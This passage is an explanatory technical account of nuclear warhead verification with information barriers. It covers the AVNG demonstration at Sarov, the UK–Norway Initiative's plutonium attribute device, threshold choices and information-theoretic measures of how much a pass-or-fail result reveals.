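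Two items, a ball and a thin disc, might each contain 2,100 grams of plutonium. If the system underestimates the ball's mass by 6 percent and the disc's by 1 percent, it measures the ball at 1,974 grams and the disc at 2,079 grams, so only the disc passes the 2,000-gram threshold. Repeating the measurement won't help, because this bias, unlike random counting error, is the same each time. The host has an item falsely rejected and may also reveal secret information, since an inspector with reason to think the masses are equal can infer that the shapes differ.

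Containers introduce a separate error. Göttsche and Kirchner simulated a 2-kilogram ball of plutonium in a 9975 container, which has thick insulation and a lead shield. The detectors registered 33 percent more neutrons than without the container. The insulation slowed the neutrons to energies at which the detectors catch them more easily, and scattered some back into the plutonium, where they caused more fissions. When the insulation contained boron, which absorbs slow neutrons, the increase was 22 percent. These are increases in the count, not errors in the mass, but an analyst who calibrated the counter without the container could easily get the mass wrong.

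The AVNG's designers reduced this problem by using the same type of container, the AT-400R, for both the calibration sources and the plutonium. Using the same container cannot correct for undeclared material inside it. Californium is also an imperfect substitute for plutonium because its neutrons are slightly faster. In another of Göttsche and Kirchner's simulations, with 2 kilograms of plutonium metal, this difference changed the detector's efficiency by 3.3 percent.

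The simplest protection against all these errors is to set the threshold far below the real masses. If every item contained 4 kilograms, the system would have to miss half the plutonium before a genuine item failed a 2-kilogram test. But a false item with a little over 2 kilograms would also pass.

### Two modes and an automatic shutdown

Like the Los Alamos system, the AVNG had an open mode and a closed one, which its designers called the secure mode. The operator could not switch freely between them. Containers of unclassified plutonium had two outer grooves, which optical sensors in the cavity looked for. If the grooves were missing, the system stayed in secure mode. The operator also could not measure an item until the system had completed a calibration and a background measurement.

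This arrangement partly answers the inspector's worry that a machine may behave differently once its screens are off. Langner and colleagues specified that the security equipment should not communicate with the measuring equipment, except by controlling its power, so the measuring computers could not detect which mode they were in. An inspector would still have to check that the builders had followed the specification and left no hidden connection.

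A device called the security watchdog protected the host by cutting the power if someone opened a door during a secure measurement, erasing everything in the computers' memory. It would restore the power only after the system had returned to open mode and a waiting period had passed. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* says that the finished system had no permanent memory for measurements, and that it cleared its temporary memory at the end of each operating mode and after any unexpected event.

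The secrecy made faults hard to diagnose. Langner and colleagues report that both earlier American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode that did not occur in open mode, where engineers could have seen the cause. They suggested a display of error codes that only the host could read. Because an inspector might not trust such a display, they also proposed a data barrier to show that the host was not using the display to tamper with the system.

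### The demonstration at Sarov in June 2009

The inspectors also needed plutonium samples with known contents to calibrate their instruments. IAEA inspectors normally take such samples from the stock they are checking, but at a weapons store those samples would be secret. *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, by Livke, Hauck and colleagues, describes four unclassified standards that Russian laboratories made instead and Russia's measurement authority certified. They were cans of plutonium oxide powder from the spent fuel of two types of power reactor.

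The mass threshold was now 2 kilograms and the ratio threshold 0.1. The table below gives each standard's certified values, the lights it should have produced for the presence of plutonium, its ratio and its mass, and the measurements in the published account of the demonstration.

| Plutonium | Ratio | Correct lights: presence, ratio, mass | Measurements listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 994 g | 0.072 | green, green, red | two in open mode |
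| 3,477 g | 0.072 | green, green, green | one in open mode |
| 999 g | 0.254 | green, red, red | two in open mode, one in secure mode |
| 2,006 g | 0.107 | green, red, green | none |

*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the lights were correct every time and that the detailed results in open mode matched the containers' contents. The operators also measured an "imitator" made of californium and europium, which gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium.

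The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere at Sarov, followed the work by telephone, and watched a video of it each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at a particular moment. These checks were good evidence that the video was new, but the observers still depended on Russian certificates, and on seals that another Russian laboratory had applied, to know what the cans contained.

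The operators measured the 999-gram standard, which had a ratio of 0.254, in open mode. They then filled in its grooves, removed the monitor, closed the doors and measured it again in secure mode. The standard was a sensible choice for testing whether the host had wired every light to stay green, because two lights should have been red. But the operators measured no heavy item with a low ratio in secure mode, so the observers never saw the system pass a declared weapons item under the conditions of a real inspection.

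The team then tried to disrupt the system. They opened the electronics room during secure operation, opened the neutron counter during a measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power at the circuit breaker. They also asked for a calibration with an empty container in the cavity, and the calibration failed, as it should have. Kondratov and colleagues say that the computers responded to these tests by shutting down in a controlled way and switching the system off.

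An item could also pass all three attribute tests without coming from a weapon. The 3,477-gram standard, a can of oxide powder from power-reactor fuel, turned all three lights green. The system made no mistake, because the powder did have a low isotopic ratio. But the AVNG had no test for metal, shape or age, so a host could have passed off the same can as plutonium from a weapon.

### The standard near both thresholds

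The list omits the only standard that would have tested the thresholds closely. That standard contained 2,006.3 grams of plutonium, 0.3 percent above the mass threshold, and its ratio of 0.107 was 7 percent above the ratio threshold. The other three standards were so far from the thresholds that errors of 35 percent in the final mass or ratio would not have changed which lights came on. The numbers on the monitor gave the observers better evidence of accuracy than the lights did, but Kondratov and colleagues do not report those numbers in detail.

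The lights for the missing standard would have been hard to predict because the mass calculation depends on the ratio. If the system measured the ratio 7 percent too low, the ratio light would wrongly turn green. If it measured the ratio even half a percent too high, the calculated mass would fall below 2 kilograms and the mass light would wrongly turn red. Even with perfect neutron counts, both lights would have been right only if the measured ratio was between 0.1 and about 0.1074.

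The neutron counts were probably imperfect. Slides by Livke, Bulatov and colleagues (2010), which have the same title as the paper on the standards, report tests with other neutron counters. Those measurements differed from this standard's certified mass by 4.5 percent, or about 90 grams, compared with 0.6 to 1.9 percent for the other three standards. The 90-gram error is about 14 times the standard's margin above the threshold. Impurities may partly explain it. According to the paper, the powder contained about 0.13 percent fluorine, although the specification allowed only 0.005 percent, and fluorine readily emits neutrons when alpha particles strike it.

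None of the papers explains why the standard is missing from the demonstration. The team may have avoided an item that could turn on the wrong light in front of visitors, or may have run out of time. The team may also have measured the standard earlier, since *Testing the AVNG* reports tests of the thresholds with the plutonium standards before the Americans arrived.

### Why 2 kilograms?

The published accounts of the AVNG give no reason for the 2-kilogram threshold. Langner and colleagues had no number in 2001, and *Progress of the AVNG System*, from 2005, still refers only to "an agreed to threshold value". The papers on the demonstration use 2 kilograms without explaining why. Göttsche and Kirchner complain more generally that little has been published about why governments chose particular attributes.

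The most plausible explanation is how Russia planned to fill the store at Mayak, where the AVNG was meant to be used. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), Russian officials said they would reshape all plutonium components before sending them there. Russian negotiators told the Americans that this was to keep sensitive information from IAEA inspectors. GAO also reports that 50 tonnes of plutonium would fill about half of the store's 25,000 container spaces, or about 4 kilograms per container. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona later reported a smaller plan, for 25 tonnes in a quarter of the store. If that means a quarter of the container spaces, the average is again 4 kilograms.

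A threshold of 2 kilograms would be half the expected contents of a container, leaving ample room for a biased measurement. It would also reveal very little about Russian weapons, because once a host has melted and recast its pits, the amount in each container depends on how workers packed it, and a green light gives no direct information about any design. The experts could then have chosen a threshold much higher than 500 grams without asking Russia to disclose the minimum mass of its pits. This explanation fits the remark that the threshold would be specific to the inventory, but it is inferred from the storage plans, and the negotiators may have had another reason.

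It also depends on Russia having reshaped the plutonium. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) describes 25 tons at Mayak as plutonium "in pits". The phrase may loosely mean plutonium that came from pits, or Russia may have changed its plans after 1999. GAO's account is better evidence of what the negotiators expected, because it dates from the time of the talks and reports what Russian officials told them. But if the containers hold intact pits, a green light at 2 kilograms would disclose a fact about a Russian weapon component, so the threshold would be far more sensitive.

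The choice of threshold also affected how much plutonium inspectors could confirm. Mayak was a store of material, so the total mass mattered more than the number of items. If 12,500 containers each passed a 2-kilogram test, inspectors could conclude that the store held at least 25 tonnes, half of the planned 50 tonnes. With a 500-gram threshold, the same number of passes would have confirmed only 6.25 tonnes.

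## The UK–Norway Initiative and an inspector without nuclear weapons

American and Russian weapons laboratories designed the AVNG, but IAEA inspectors would have had to rely on its lights. In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began a project in which the inspecting side would help design the instrument. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe it as the first attempt by a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them to do this kind of research together.

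Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevents a British host from showing Norwegian inspectors classified weapon measurements, even if British law would allow it. Under Article II, Norway has promised not to receive or make nuclear weapons. The partners therefore wrote that inspectors, as well as hosts, must make sure that no information useful for building a weapon is shared.

The same restriction applied while the partners were designing the device. Their joint account, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), states that they never discussed or used such information, "either explicitly or tacitly". Avoiding tacit disclosure is difficult when people design something together. If a Norwegian engineer proposed a mass threshold of 3 kilograms and a British colleague advised a lower one, the advice alone would suggest something about British pits. The Americans who prepared the Los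 Alamos demonstration could consult classified data among themselves and then announce a threshold. A British team could do the same, but its Norwegian partners would then have to accept a number without knowing why it was chosen.

### Cobalt-60 in place of plutonium

The partners began with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that cannot fuel a nuclear explosion. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, this let both teams talk freely about every technical problem. It also made the first version easier to build, because cobalt-60 emits two strong gamma rays, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV, whereas plutonium has many weaker peaks, some close together. In *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009) planned to test first for the presence of cobalt-60 and later for isotopic ratios,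 perhaps by adding cobalt-57.

The two countries agreed on a design and each built a prototype. A germanium detector sends its signals to a battery-powered electronic unit, where software checks whether the gamma-ray energies match those of the declared material. A light turns green if they match, and red if there is too little of the material or none. The unit then deletes the data.

In June 2009 the partners tried both prototypes in an exercise in Norway. They reversed their real roles: Norway played a nuclear-armed host called Torland, and the United Kingdom played inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. A cobalt source represented the pit of a mock bomb. The hosts took the bomb apart over several days, presenting the source in a different sealed container at each stage. The information barrier confirmed the declared material all four times the inspectors used it.

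Those results showed that the prototypes worked outside a laboratory. But a unit with its light wired to stay green would have given the same four results, so the exercise was a weak test against cheating. The inspectors' other checks gave more protection. They sealed the container that held the source and used ordinary radiation detectors, without a barrier, to confirm that the other containers held nothing radioactive. They reported high confidence that the declared item went through the whole process, but none of their checks could confirm that it had been a bomb of the declared type.

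### How each side could check the device

Reistad and colleagues assumed that neither side would trust a device it had not helped to develop. They also expected complex equipment to be hard to authenticate, and thought even a successful authentication would be hard to explain to officials who lacked technical training. The partners therefore used ordinary commercial components and divided the electronics into modules.

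Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away and examine it. A host who has tampered with a module risks handing over the evidence. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processes the data, because that module has handled the host's secret spectrum. But the same module controls which light comes on, so the inspector has to rely on checks made beforehand and on knowing that nobody has altered it since.

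The partners wrote the software for the later plutonium version twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to find out which was easier to authenticate. Ada is a high-level programming language that is fairly easy to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into the instructions that the processor runs. An inspector who has read the Ada code must therefore still trust the compiler. Assembly language is harder to read but much closer to those instructions. Running both versions on the same data could also expose a programming error in one of them, but not a mistake in the mathematics, which is the same in both.

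In *Use of artificial neural networks in measuring characteristics of shielded plutonium*, Aitkenhead, Owen and Chambers (2012) tried a very different method. They trained neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, on more than 400 gamma-ray spectra to recognise plutonium and estimate its isotopic ratio and age. Such a network may cope well with spectra distorted by shielding, but its behaviour depends on numbers it learned in training, which are harder for an inspector to check than a short written calculation.

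#### When the inspector knows too little about the container

In December 2010 the partners held another exercise, at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), with Norway now playing the inspector. The hosts supplied and operated all the equipment. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, reports that the hosts limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors.

The hosts also refused to discuss how the container was built. Without that information, the Norwegians could not judge how a radiation detector would perform beside it or how the hosts might fool the detector, so they never worked out a suitable plan for using one. UKNI's presentation *The United Kingdom* (2012) records that the Norwegians completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

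The planners had told the hosts to put security first and to respond to the inspectors' requests rather than offer help, so the exercise is poor evidence of how much confidence a real inspection would produce. But it did reveal a problem that better electronics would not solve. Even an inspector who understands every component of an information barrier may be unable to interpret a green light without knowing what is between the detector and the item.

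### The test for plutonium

The plutonium version checks whether plutonium-239 is present and whether there is enough of it relative to plutonium-240. According to the partners' 2015 paper, the item passes if the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. They chose this second check because a host may regard the exact isotopic composition of its plutonium as sensitive.

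Weapons-grade plutonium has a ratio above the partners' threshold because they divided plutonium-239 by plutonium-240, the inverse of the Los Alamos ratio. The Los Alamos threshold of less than 0.1 is equivalent to more than 10 on the British and Norwegian scale. On that scale, the oxide that the Russians saw at Los Alamos has a ratio of about 16, and reactor-grade plutonium has a ratio of about 4. The 2015 paper gives no number for the partners' threshold. It uses "weapons grade" for plutonium with more than a "predefined fraction" of plutonium-239, without tying the term to any country's definition.

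The partners put a detailed algorithm on the project's website, according to Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*. Haugstad (2012), in *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger*, a report from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explains the physics behind such a calculation. The device's peak fitting and corrections may differ in detail, but a ratio test of this kind has five steps:

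1. Record a gamma-ray spectrum and look for the peaks of plutonium-239. If they are missing, the item fails.
2. Choose one peak from each isotope, close together in energy. Haugstad suggests 652 keV for plutonium-239 and 642 keV for plutonium-240.
3. Fit a curve to each peak and subtract the background, leaving the counts that belong to the peak.
4. Correct for how readily each isotope emits its gamma ray, and divide to get the ratio of the masses.
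5. Compare the ratio with the threshold, and turn on the green or red light.

The correction in step 4 is large. A gram of plutonium-240 decays about 3.7 times as often as a gram of plutonium-239, and each decay is about twice as likely to produce the chosen gamma ray. Gram for gram, plutonium-240 therefore emits about 7.2 times as many of these rays. If C239 and C240 are the counts in the two peaks, and the detector is equally sensitive at both energies, then:

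plutonium-239 ÷ plutonium-240 = 7.2 × (C239 ÷ C240)

For example, with 10,000 counts in the plutonium-239 peak and 3,600 in the plutonium-240 peak, the ratio is 20, and the item would easily pass a threshold of 10.

The two peaks need to be close in energy because plutonium and the materials around it absorb gamma rays of similar energy to nearly the same extent. If half the rays at 652 keV are absorbed, about half of those at 642 keV are too, and the loss cancels out when the software divides one count by the other. The calculation therefore doesn't require the size or shape of the pit. This made the ratio a convenient attribute for the partnership, because Norwegian engineers could write and check the whole calculation without learning anything about a weapon.

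### Why the device does not measure mass

The 2009 slides listed mass among the properties that a host might declare, and in 2010 the partners still planned to add a mass threshold. The device they described in 2015 had no mass threshold, and their paper does not explain why. The project's publications mention secrecy, simplicity and the difficulty of the measurement as concerns.

The partners wrote in 2010 that an information barrier can include a mass threshold only if the host gives some indication of the mass, and that the host has to decide how much it can safely declare. The published American minimum of 500 grams would not have solved this for a British host, because it applies only to American pits. The partners also noted that each new function had made the system more complex and that this was likely to continue.

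Haugstad explains why mass is difficult to measure. The cancellation that makes the ratio easy to calculate does not help, because a mass estimate depends on the total number of gamma rays that escape. Materials around the pit absorb an unknown and possibly enormous share of them, and even a bare pit absorbs most of its own. Adding a neutron measurement, as the Americans did at Los Alamos, would give a good estimate, but the combined data would also reveal sensitive details of the pit's construction to anyone who saw them.

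The omission probably had more to do with the difficulty of the measurement and the wish for a simple device than with secrecy. A real inspection could not use a mass threshold if the host disclosed nothing about mass, but the partners in this research project could still have chosen an arbitrary threshold and tested it on unclassified samples of known mass. To do so reliably, they would have needed a neutron counter as well as the germanium detector, and both sides would have had more electronics and software to check.

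### Tests on plutonium and spent fuel

The partners first tested the device in autumn 2012 at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland, using a range of plutonium samples that each weighed hundreds of grams. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. The partners then revised the analysis to improve its accuracy, and in 2014 they tested the device against internationally recognised plutonium standards. They used the results to estimate how often it would falsely accept or reject an item in a laboratory, but their 2015 paper does not give the rates. The paper also describes the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

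In 2019, Ole Reistad, Syed and other Norwegian researchers applied the algorithm to plutonium spectra from the original project and found a few discrepancies in how it fitted the peaks. They also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they studied how other radioactive sources could distort the result. Reistad had helped to lead the Initiative, so the criticism came partly from inside the project, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults.

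An error in the background matters most when an item is near the threshold. Suppose an item gives 10,000 counts in the plutonium-239 peak and 8,000 in the plutonium-240 peak, which correspond to an isotopic ratio of 9. It should fail a threshold of 10. If the software subtracts too much background and leaves only 7,040 counts in the second peak, the ratio rises to 10.2 and the item passes. A host could also try to raise the ratio by adding a source that increases the count in the plutonium-239 peak.

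Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the algorithm on gamma-ray data from spent fuel assemblies with different amounts of plutonium. They compared the results with those of PC-FRAM, an established program for measuring isotopic composition. The preliminary results of the two methods agreed well, though some differed. The researchers attributed the differences to other radioactive nuclei in the fuel and to the programs' use of different parts of the spectrum.

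Spent fuel is a demanding test because it contains many other sources of gamma rays. Caesium-137, for instance, emits at 662 keV, close to a plutonium-239 peak at 658 keV. The good agreement is therefore encouraging for the basic calculation, but it does not show that the device would resist a host who had studied the algorithm and chosen an extra source to mislead it, a search that might begin with the discrepancies.

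### What a pass establishes

If the device works and nobody has interfered with the measurement, a green light means the container holds some plutonium and its ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above the threshold. This would rule out an empty container or one that held only typical reactor-grade plutonium, but not one that held plutonium oxide. With a threshold of 10, the can of power-reactor oxide that turned all three AVNG lights green would pass too, since its ratio was about 14.

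The result also does not establish a useful minimum mass. The device needs enough gamma rays to distinguish the peaks, but how much plutonium that takes depends on the distance, the container and the counting time. If 50 grams were enough, a host could divide 4 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium among 80 containers, and all 80 would pass. The 500-gram threshold used at Los Alamos would have limited the same host to fewer than eight passing containers.

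The device is more useful for tracking an item that the inspector already has reason to believe is genuine. Seals and continuous surveillance can show that nobody swapped the item as it moved between two rooms, and a green light at each stage adds evidence that the plutonium is still in the declared container. Establishing at the outset that the item is a real warhead is harder, and the partners called this the "initialisation problem". They thought an information barrier could only ever show that an item was consistent with a nuclear weapon. A study by AWE points out that even an inspector who knows a warhead is genuine may not know whether it came from the stockpile that the host promised to reduce.

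Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a country without nuclear weapons could help follow an item through dismantlement, but they were unsure how it could help solve the initialisation problem. Norwegian inspectors have never seen a real warhead and are not allowed to learn what measurements one should produce. Haugstad, for example, had to work from a generic model in a 1990 journal article. A more selective test would need thresholds closer to the properties of real weapons, which the host might be unable to justify to these inspectors.

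## How much a pass-or-fail result reveals and how much it proves

Governments have mostly relied on judgement to decide how close a threshold can safely come to the properties of real weapons. In 2020 Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, proposed a way to calculate it. They observed in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that engineers had designed information barriers by rules of thumb, such as keeping the equipment simple, with little theory of what a barrier can achieve.

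### What a perfect barrier would require

Let X be the fact that the host wants to protect, such as the mass of a pit, and let Y be the answer on the display. The barrier protects X perfectly if:

p(X|Y) = p(X)

Here p(X) is the probability the inspector assigns to each possible value of X before the inspection, and p(X|Y) is the probability after seeing the answer, Y. If the two are equal for every answer, the inspector has learned nothing about X. Statisticians then call X and Y independent.

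A useful test can rarely meet this condition. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* (2002), a Los Alamos paper, requires a demonstrated causal link between the displayed attributes and the classified measurements, which is nearly the opposite of independence. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, add that a barrier that protects the host's secrets well also keeps evidence from the inspector equally well, so it has to release something. A light wired to stay green would satisfy the equation but prove nothing. A test that really measures the item can satisfy it only if the secret is unrelated to the question, or if the inspector already knows what result a genuine item will give.

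When the condition fails, Reinhardt and colleagues measure the leak by the mutual information between the secret and the answer:

I(X;Y) = sum over answers y of p(y) × [sum over values x of p(x|y) × log₂(p(x|y) ÷ p(x))]

The part in square brackets measures how far one answer shifts the inspector's beliefs. The formula averages this over the possible answers, weighting each by the probability the inspector gave it beforehand. The result is in bits. An inspector who thinks yes and no equally likely gains one bit from an accurate answer, which is the most a single yes-or-no answer can give on average.

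The size of the leak depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, called the prior. The host cannot know the prior, especially if the inspector's government has its own intelligence. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore search through every possible prior and report the largest leak they find. They considered assuming that the inspector thinks all possibilities equally likely, or letting the host estimate the prior. They rejected both because the two sides are supposed to calculate the leak together, and both should be able to agree on limiting the worst case.

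The calculation also requires knowing how often the equipment gives each answer for each kind of item. The parties can measure those rates jointly on unclassified objects, but they also have to agree on what X is. In the slides for their talk, Reinhardt and colleagues suggest a standard set of protected properties. Even such a list could be sensitive, because a host that insists on protecting an unexpected property draws attention to it.

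### Two isotopes and two barriers

To test the idea, the Sandia group simulated an inspection in which a genuine item contains caesium-137 and one other isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The inspector knows about the caesium. The host wants to prove that the item is genuine without revealing the second isotope, so there is at most one bit to protect. A detector counts gamma rays between 579 and 735 keV, and the container can hold six things:

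| Contents | Genuine? | Average counts per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 5 |
| Caesium and cobalt | yes | 1,510 |
| Caesium and yttrium | yes | 1,450 |
| Caesium only | no | 1,020 |
| Caesium and too much cobalt | no | 1,750 |
| Caesium and too much yttrium | no | 1,700 |

One barrier, design A, shows "Valid" if the count falls in a single range around the counts of both genuine items. The range runs from C − n√C to C + n√C, where C is its centre, √C is the typical random fluctuation and n is a setting the designers choose. Design B uses two ranges of the same kind, one around each item's count.

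With design A, the worst-case leak reached nearly 0.8 bits at a setting of about 3.75. Below a setting of 1, the leak was very small and the inspector still learned a reasonable amount about whether the item was genuine. At some settings, design B gave the inspector more than 0.6 bits about whether the item was genuine, but it leaked a lot about the second isotope at every setting. The group concluded that a single range with n below 1 might be a reasonable design in this case, and warned that the result does not apply to other detectors, items or fakes.

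The large leak at the wider range comes from the worst-case prior. At 3.75 both genuine items almost always pass, so a pass does not by itself distinguish cobalt from yttrium. But suppose an inspector already believes that the container holds either the genuine yttrium item or the fake with too much cobalt. "Valid" then means yttrium and "Invalid" means cobalt, and this inspector learns most of the secret because the test is good at catching fakes.

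The safer setting also rejects more genuine items. At n = 2, the paper gives pass rates of 91 and 92 percent for the two genuine items, although its table prints them one row too low. The published count rates imply that a genuine item would pass only a little over half the time at n = 1, and about 30 percent of the time at n = 0.5. Such a barrier reveals so little partly because its results depend heavily on chance. Comparing the designs at the same n also makes design A look better than it should, because design B would pass a genuine item about 84 percent of the time at n = 1.

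The worst-case measure is therefore cautious, but it does not help the parties choose between mass thresholds. If possible masses lie on both sides of an accurate test's threshold, an inspector who thought the two sides equally likely would gain a full bit from the result, so the worst case is one bit whether the threshold is 2 kilograms or 4. The parties can compare thresholds only if they limit the beliefs they consider, for example to those that fit the published facts.

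### A worked example with mass

In this invented example, an outsider thinks an item contains between 1 and 8 kilograms of plutonium, with every mass in that range equally likely, and the test makes no errors. If the outsider gave an answer probability p beforehand, that answer provides log₂(1 ÷ p) bits about the mass.

With a threshold of 2 kilograms, six of the seven kilograms in the range lie above it, so the outsider expects a pass with probability 6/7. A pass therefore gives log₂(7/6) = 0.22 bits of information. A fail has a probability of 1/7 and gives log₂(7) = 2.81 bits, because it narrows the mass to between 1 and 2 kilograms. The last column of the table below shows how many passing items a cheating host could make by dividing slightly more than 40 kilograms of plutonium.

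| Threshold | Chance of a pass | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits | Passing items from 40 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 100% | 0 | – | 0 | 80 |
| 2 kg | 86% | 0.22 | 2.81 | 0.59 | 20 |
| 4 kg | 57% | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 7 kg | 14% | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 5 |

A threshold of 0.5 kilograms reveals nothing here because the outsider had already ruled out anything below 1 kilogram. Someone who thought every mass from 0 to 8 kilograms equally likely would gain about 0.09 bits from the same pass. A loose upper limit can be just as harmless. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) put the critical mass for a pit of weapons-grade plutonium at about 6 kilograms, so they call it useless for inspectors to know that such a pit has less than 10 kilograms.

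The averages in the table can mislead a host. The average is 0.59 bits for both the 2-kilogram and 7-kilogram thresholds, but a host whose items all weigh 7.5 kilograms will see only passes. A pass reveals 0.22 bits at the 2-kilogram threshold and 2.81 bits at the 7-kilogram threshold.

Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, had made this kind of objection two years before the Sandia proposal. Mutual information gives the average amount an inspector learns only if the inspector's prior is correct, they argue, and if it were correct the host would have no secret left to protect. Their alternative measures how much closer the inspector's beliefs come to the truth. They show that, averaged over the possible results, this has two parts:

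total learning = natural learning + corrective learning

Natural learning is the mutual information calculated with the true probabilities, which the host knows. Corrective learning depends on how wrong the inspector was about the results to expect. For the host with 7.5-kilogram items, natural learning is zero because the result is always the same. All 2.81 bits at the 7-kilogram threshold are corrective, because the inspector had wrongly thought a pass unlikely.

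This measure fits a threshold test better than the Sandia average, which cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no answer. But it gives the host less reassurance. Natural learning, which the host can calculate without guessing what the inspector believes, is only a lower bound on the leak. Calculating the corrective part requires such a guess, and Macdonald and Kemp show that this part has no general upper limit.

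They also object that an inspector can become more certain of something false. In one of their simulations, a secret random number distorted the data from 10,000 imaginary warheads, and the inspector's estimates settled an average of 9.5 away from the true values, which averaged 40. The entropy measure, which counts any loss of uncertainty as learning, rose almost as it had with undistorted data, but their own measure fell in almost all cases. Their measure gives the more sensible result, because the host has lost nothing when the inspector settles on a wrong value.

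Neither measure accounts for how valuable a bit is to a rival. Learning whether a mass is an odd or even number of grams would give a rival one bit, probably a useless one, while a fraction of a bit about an unusual design could matter a great deal. Macdonald and Kemp suggest that the host weight each property by its importance. The host would probably have to keep the weights secret, because the inspector could learn from them which properties matter most.

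The figures in the table also assume that the inspector gets only one answer. An inspector who could choose a new threshold after each answer could halve the remaining range each time. Three answers would reduce the 7-kilogram range to less than 1 kilogram, and ten would reduce it to about 7 grams. An agreement therefore has to fix the threshold in advance. A host that signs two agreements with different thresholds must also consider what someone could learn by combining the results.

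### What the host gives away by agreeing

In the worked example, the inspector may learn something about the mass before the measurement. A host that agrees to a threshold of 2 kilograms presumably expects all its genuine items to pass, since if one failed, the host would lose credit under the treaty and reveal that the item was lighter than 2 kilograms. An inspector who reasons this way can rule out masses between 1 and 2 kilograms, and so gains the 0.22 bits, as soon as the host agrees. For a genuine item, the later green light adds no information about the mass and only checks whether the host was telling the truth.

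Unlike any single measurement, the agreement also gives the inspector some information about every item on the list, including types that no one has measured yet.

A refusal can reveal more than an agreement. Suppose the host has one type of item, and the inspector proposes a threshold of 4 kilograms. The host declines but accepts 2. If the host would decline only because the item would fail at 4 kilograms, the item's mass must be between 2 and 4. This narrows the original seven-kilogram range to two kilograms and gives the inspector log₂(7/2) = 1.81 bits, more than twice what a pass at 4 kilograms would have given.

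In practice the inspector cannot be sure why the host rejected a proposed threshold. The host might have wanted a wider margin for measurement error, or it might refuse every number except one it has already published. Such a fixed policy protects the host well, because officials would give the same reply whatever the items contained. But it works only if the host also refuses harmless proposals, which means giving up some stronger tests that it could safely have accepted.

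Experience with the AVNG supports the concern about negotiations. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, writes that the agreed attributes themselves had sensitive aspects. The American and Russian experts dealt with this by assuming from the start that every attribute needed an information barrier, so Russia did not have to analyze what each measurement might reveal. Without that assumption, Luke says, the Americans could not have joined discussions about the nature of the attributes.

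### What a low threshold lets through

A low threshold protects the host, but it also lets a cheating host split its plutonium into more passing items, as the last column of the table shows. Göttsche and Kirchner warn that a threshold too far from the real value no longer distinguishes warheads from other items.

The threshold sets the minimum amount of plutonium a fake must contain. To pass a 2-kilogram test that works properly, a cheating host has to put at least 2 kilograms of plutonium in the container. If a genuine item contains 4 kilograms, a fake needs half as much plutonium to pass the 2-kilogram test, and an eighth as much if the threshold is 0.5 kilograms.

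A green light also proves less if the host has planned for it. In general:

odds that the item is genuine after a pass = odds before × (chance that a genuine item passes ÷ chance that a false one passes)

Suppose an inspector thinks there is an 80 percent chance that an item is genuine, which is odds of 4 to 1. If genuine items pass 98 percent of the time and false ones pass 10 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.8 and raises the inspector's confidence to about 97.5 percent. But the 10 percent figure might come from testing scrap and other objects that nobody designed to deceive. A host that knows the threshold can build a fake that passes as often as a genuine item, and a pass then leaves the inspector's confidence at 80 percent.

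*An in-depth case study*, by Beaumont, Day and colleagues from Imperial College London and AWE, builds this suspicion into a computer model of an inspection with the UK–Norway device. The model sets the isotopic threshold at 0.1 and assumes that a host would use a substitute source only if its isotopic ratio were at least as good as a real weapon's. Catching the host then depends mostly on other measures. Inspectors can check spare copies of the device for tampering, and a portal monitor, a radiation detector at the exit or entrance, can detect a substitute source being moved.

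The group varied the mix of cheating methods in the model. The inspectors' chance of discovering a tampered device was highest, at about 20 percent, when the host tampered with the device and did not use a substitute source. Some of the probabilities in the model are arbitrary, so the figure is not an estimate for a real inspection. But the model suggests that a substitute source is harder than tampering to detect by examining the equipment, so the group recommended using a portal monitor.

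### Errors near the threshold

The worked example assumed a perfect instrument. Suppose instead that the instrument's random errors follow a bell curve and are typically 100 grams, and that a genuine item contains 2,100 grams and a false one 1,900.

| Threshold | False rejection of the 2,100 g item | False acceptance of the 1,900 g item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 g | 2% | 50% |
| 2,000 g | 16% | 16% |
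| 2,100 g | 50% | 2% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Johnson leaves the balance to be settled in each agreement because it involves difficult political and practical trade-offs. The host usually worries more about false rejection, which makes an honest party look like a cheat, and the inspector about false acceptance.

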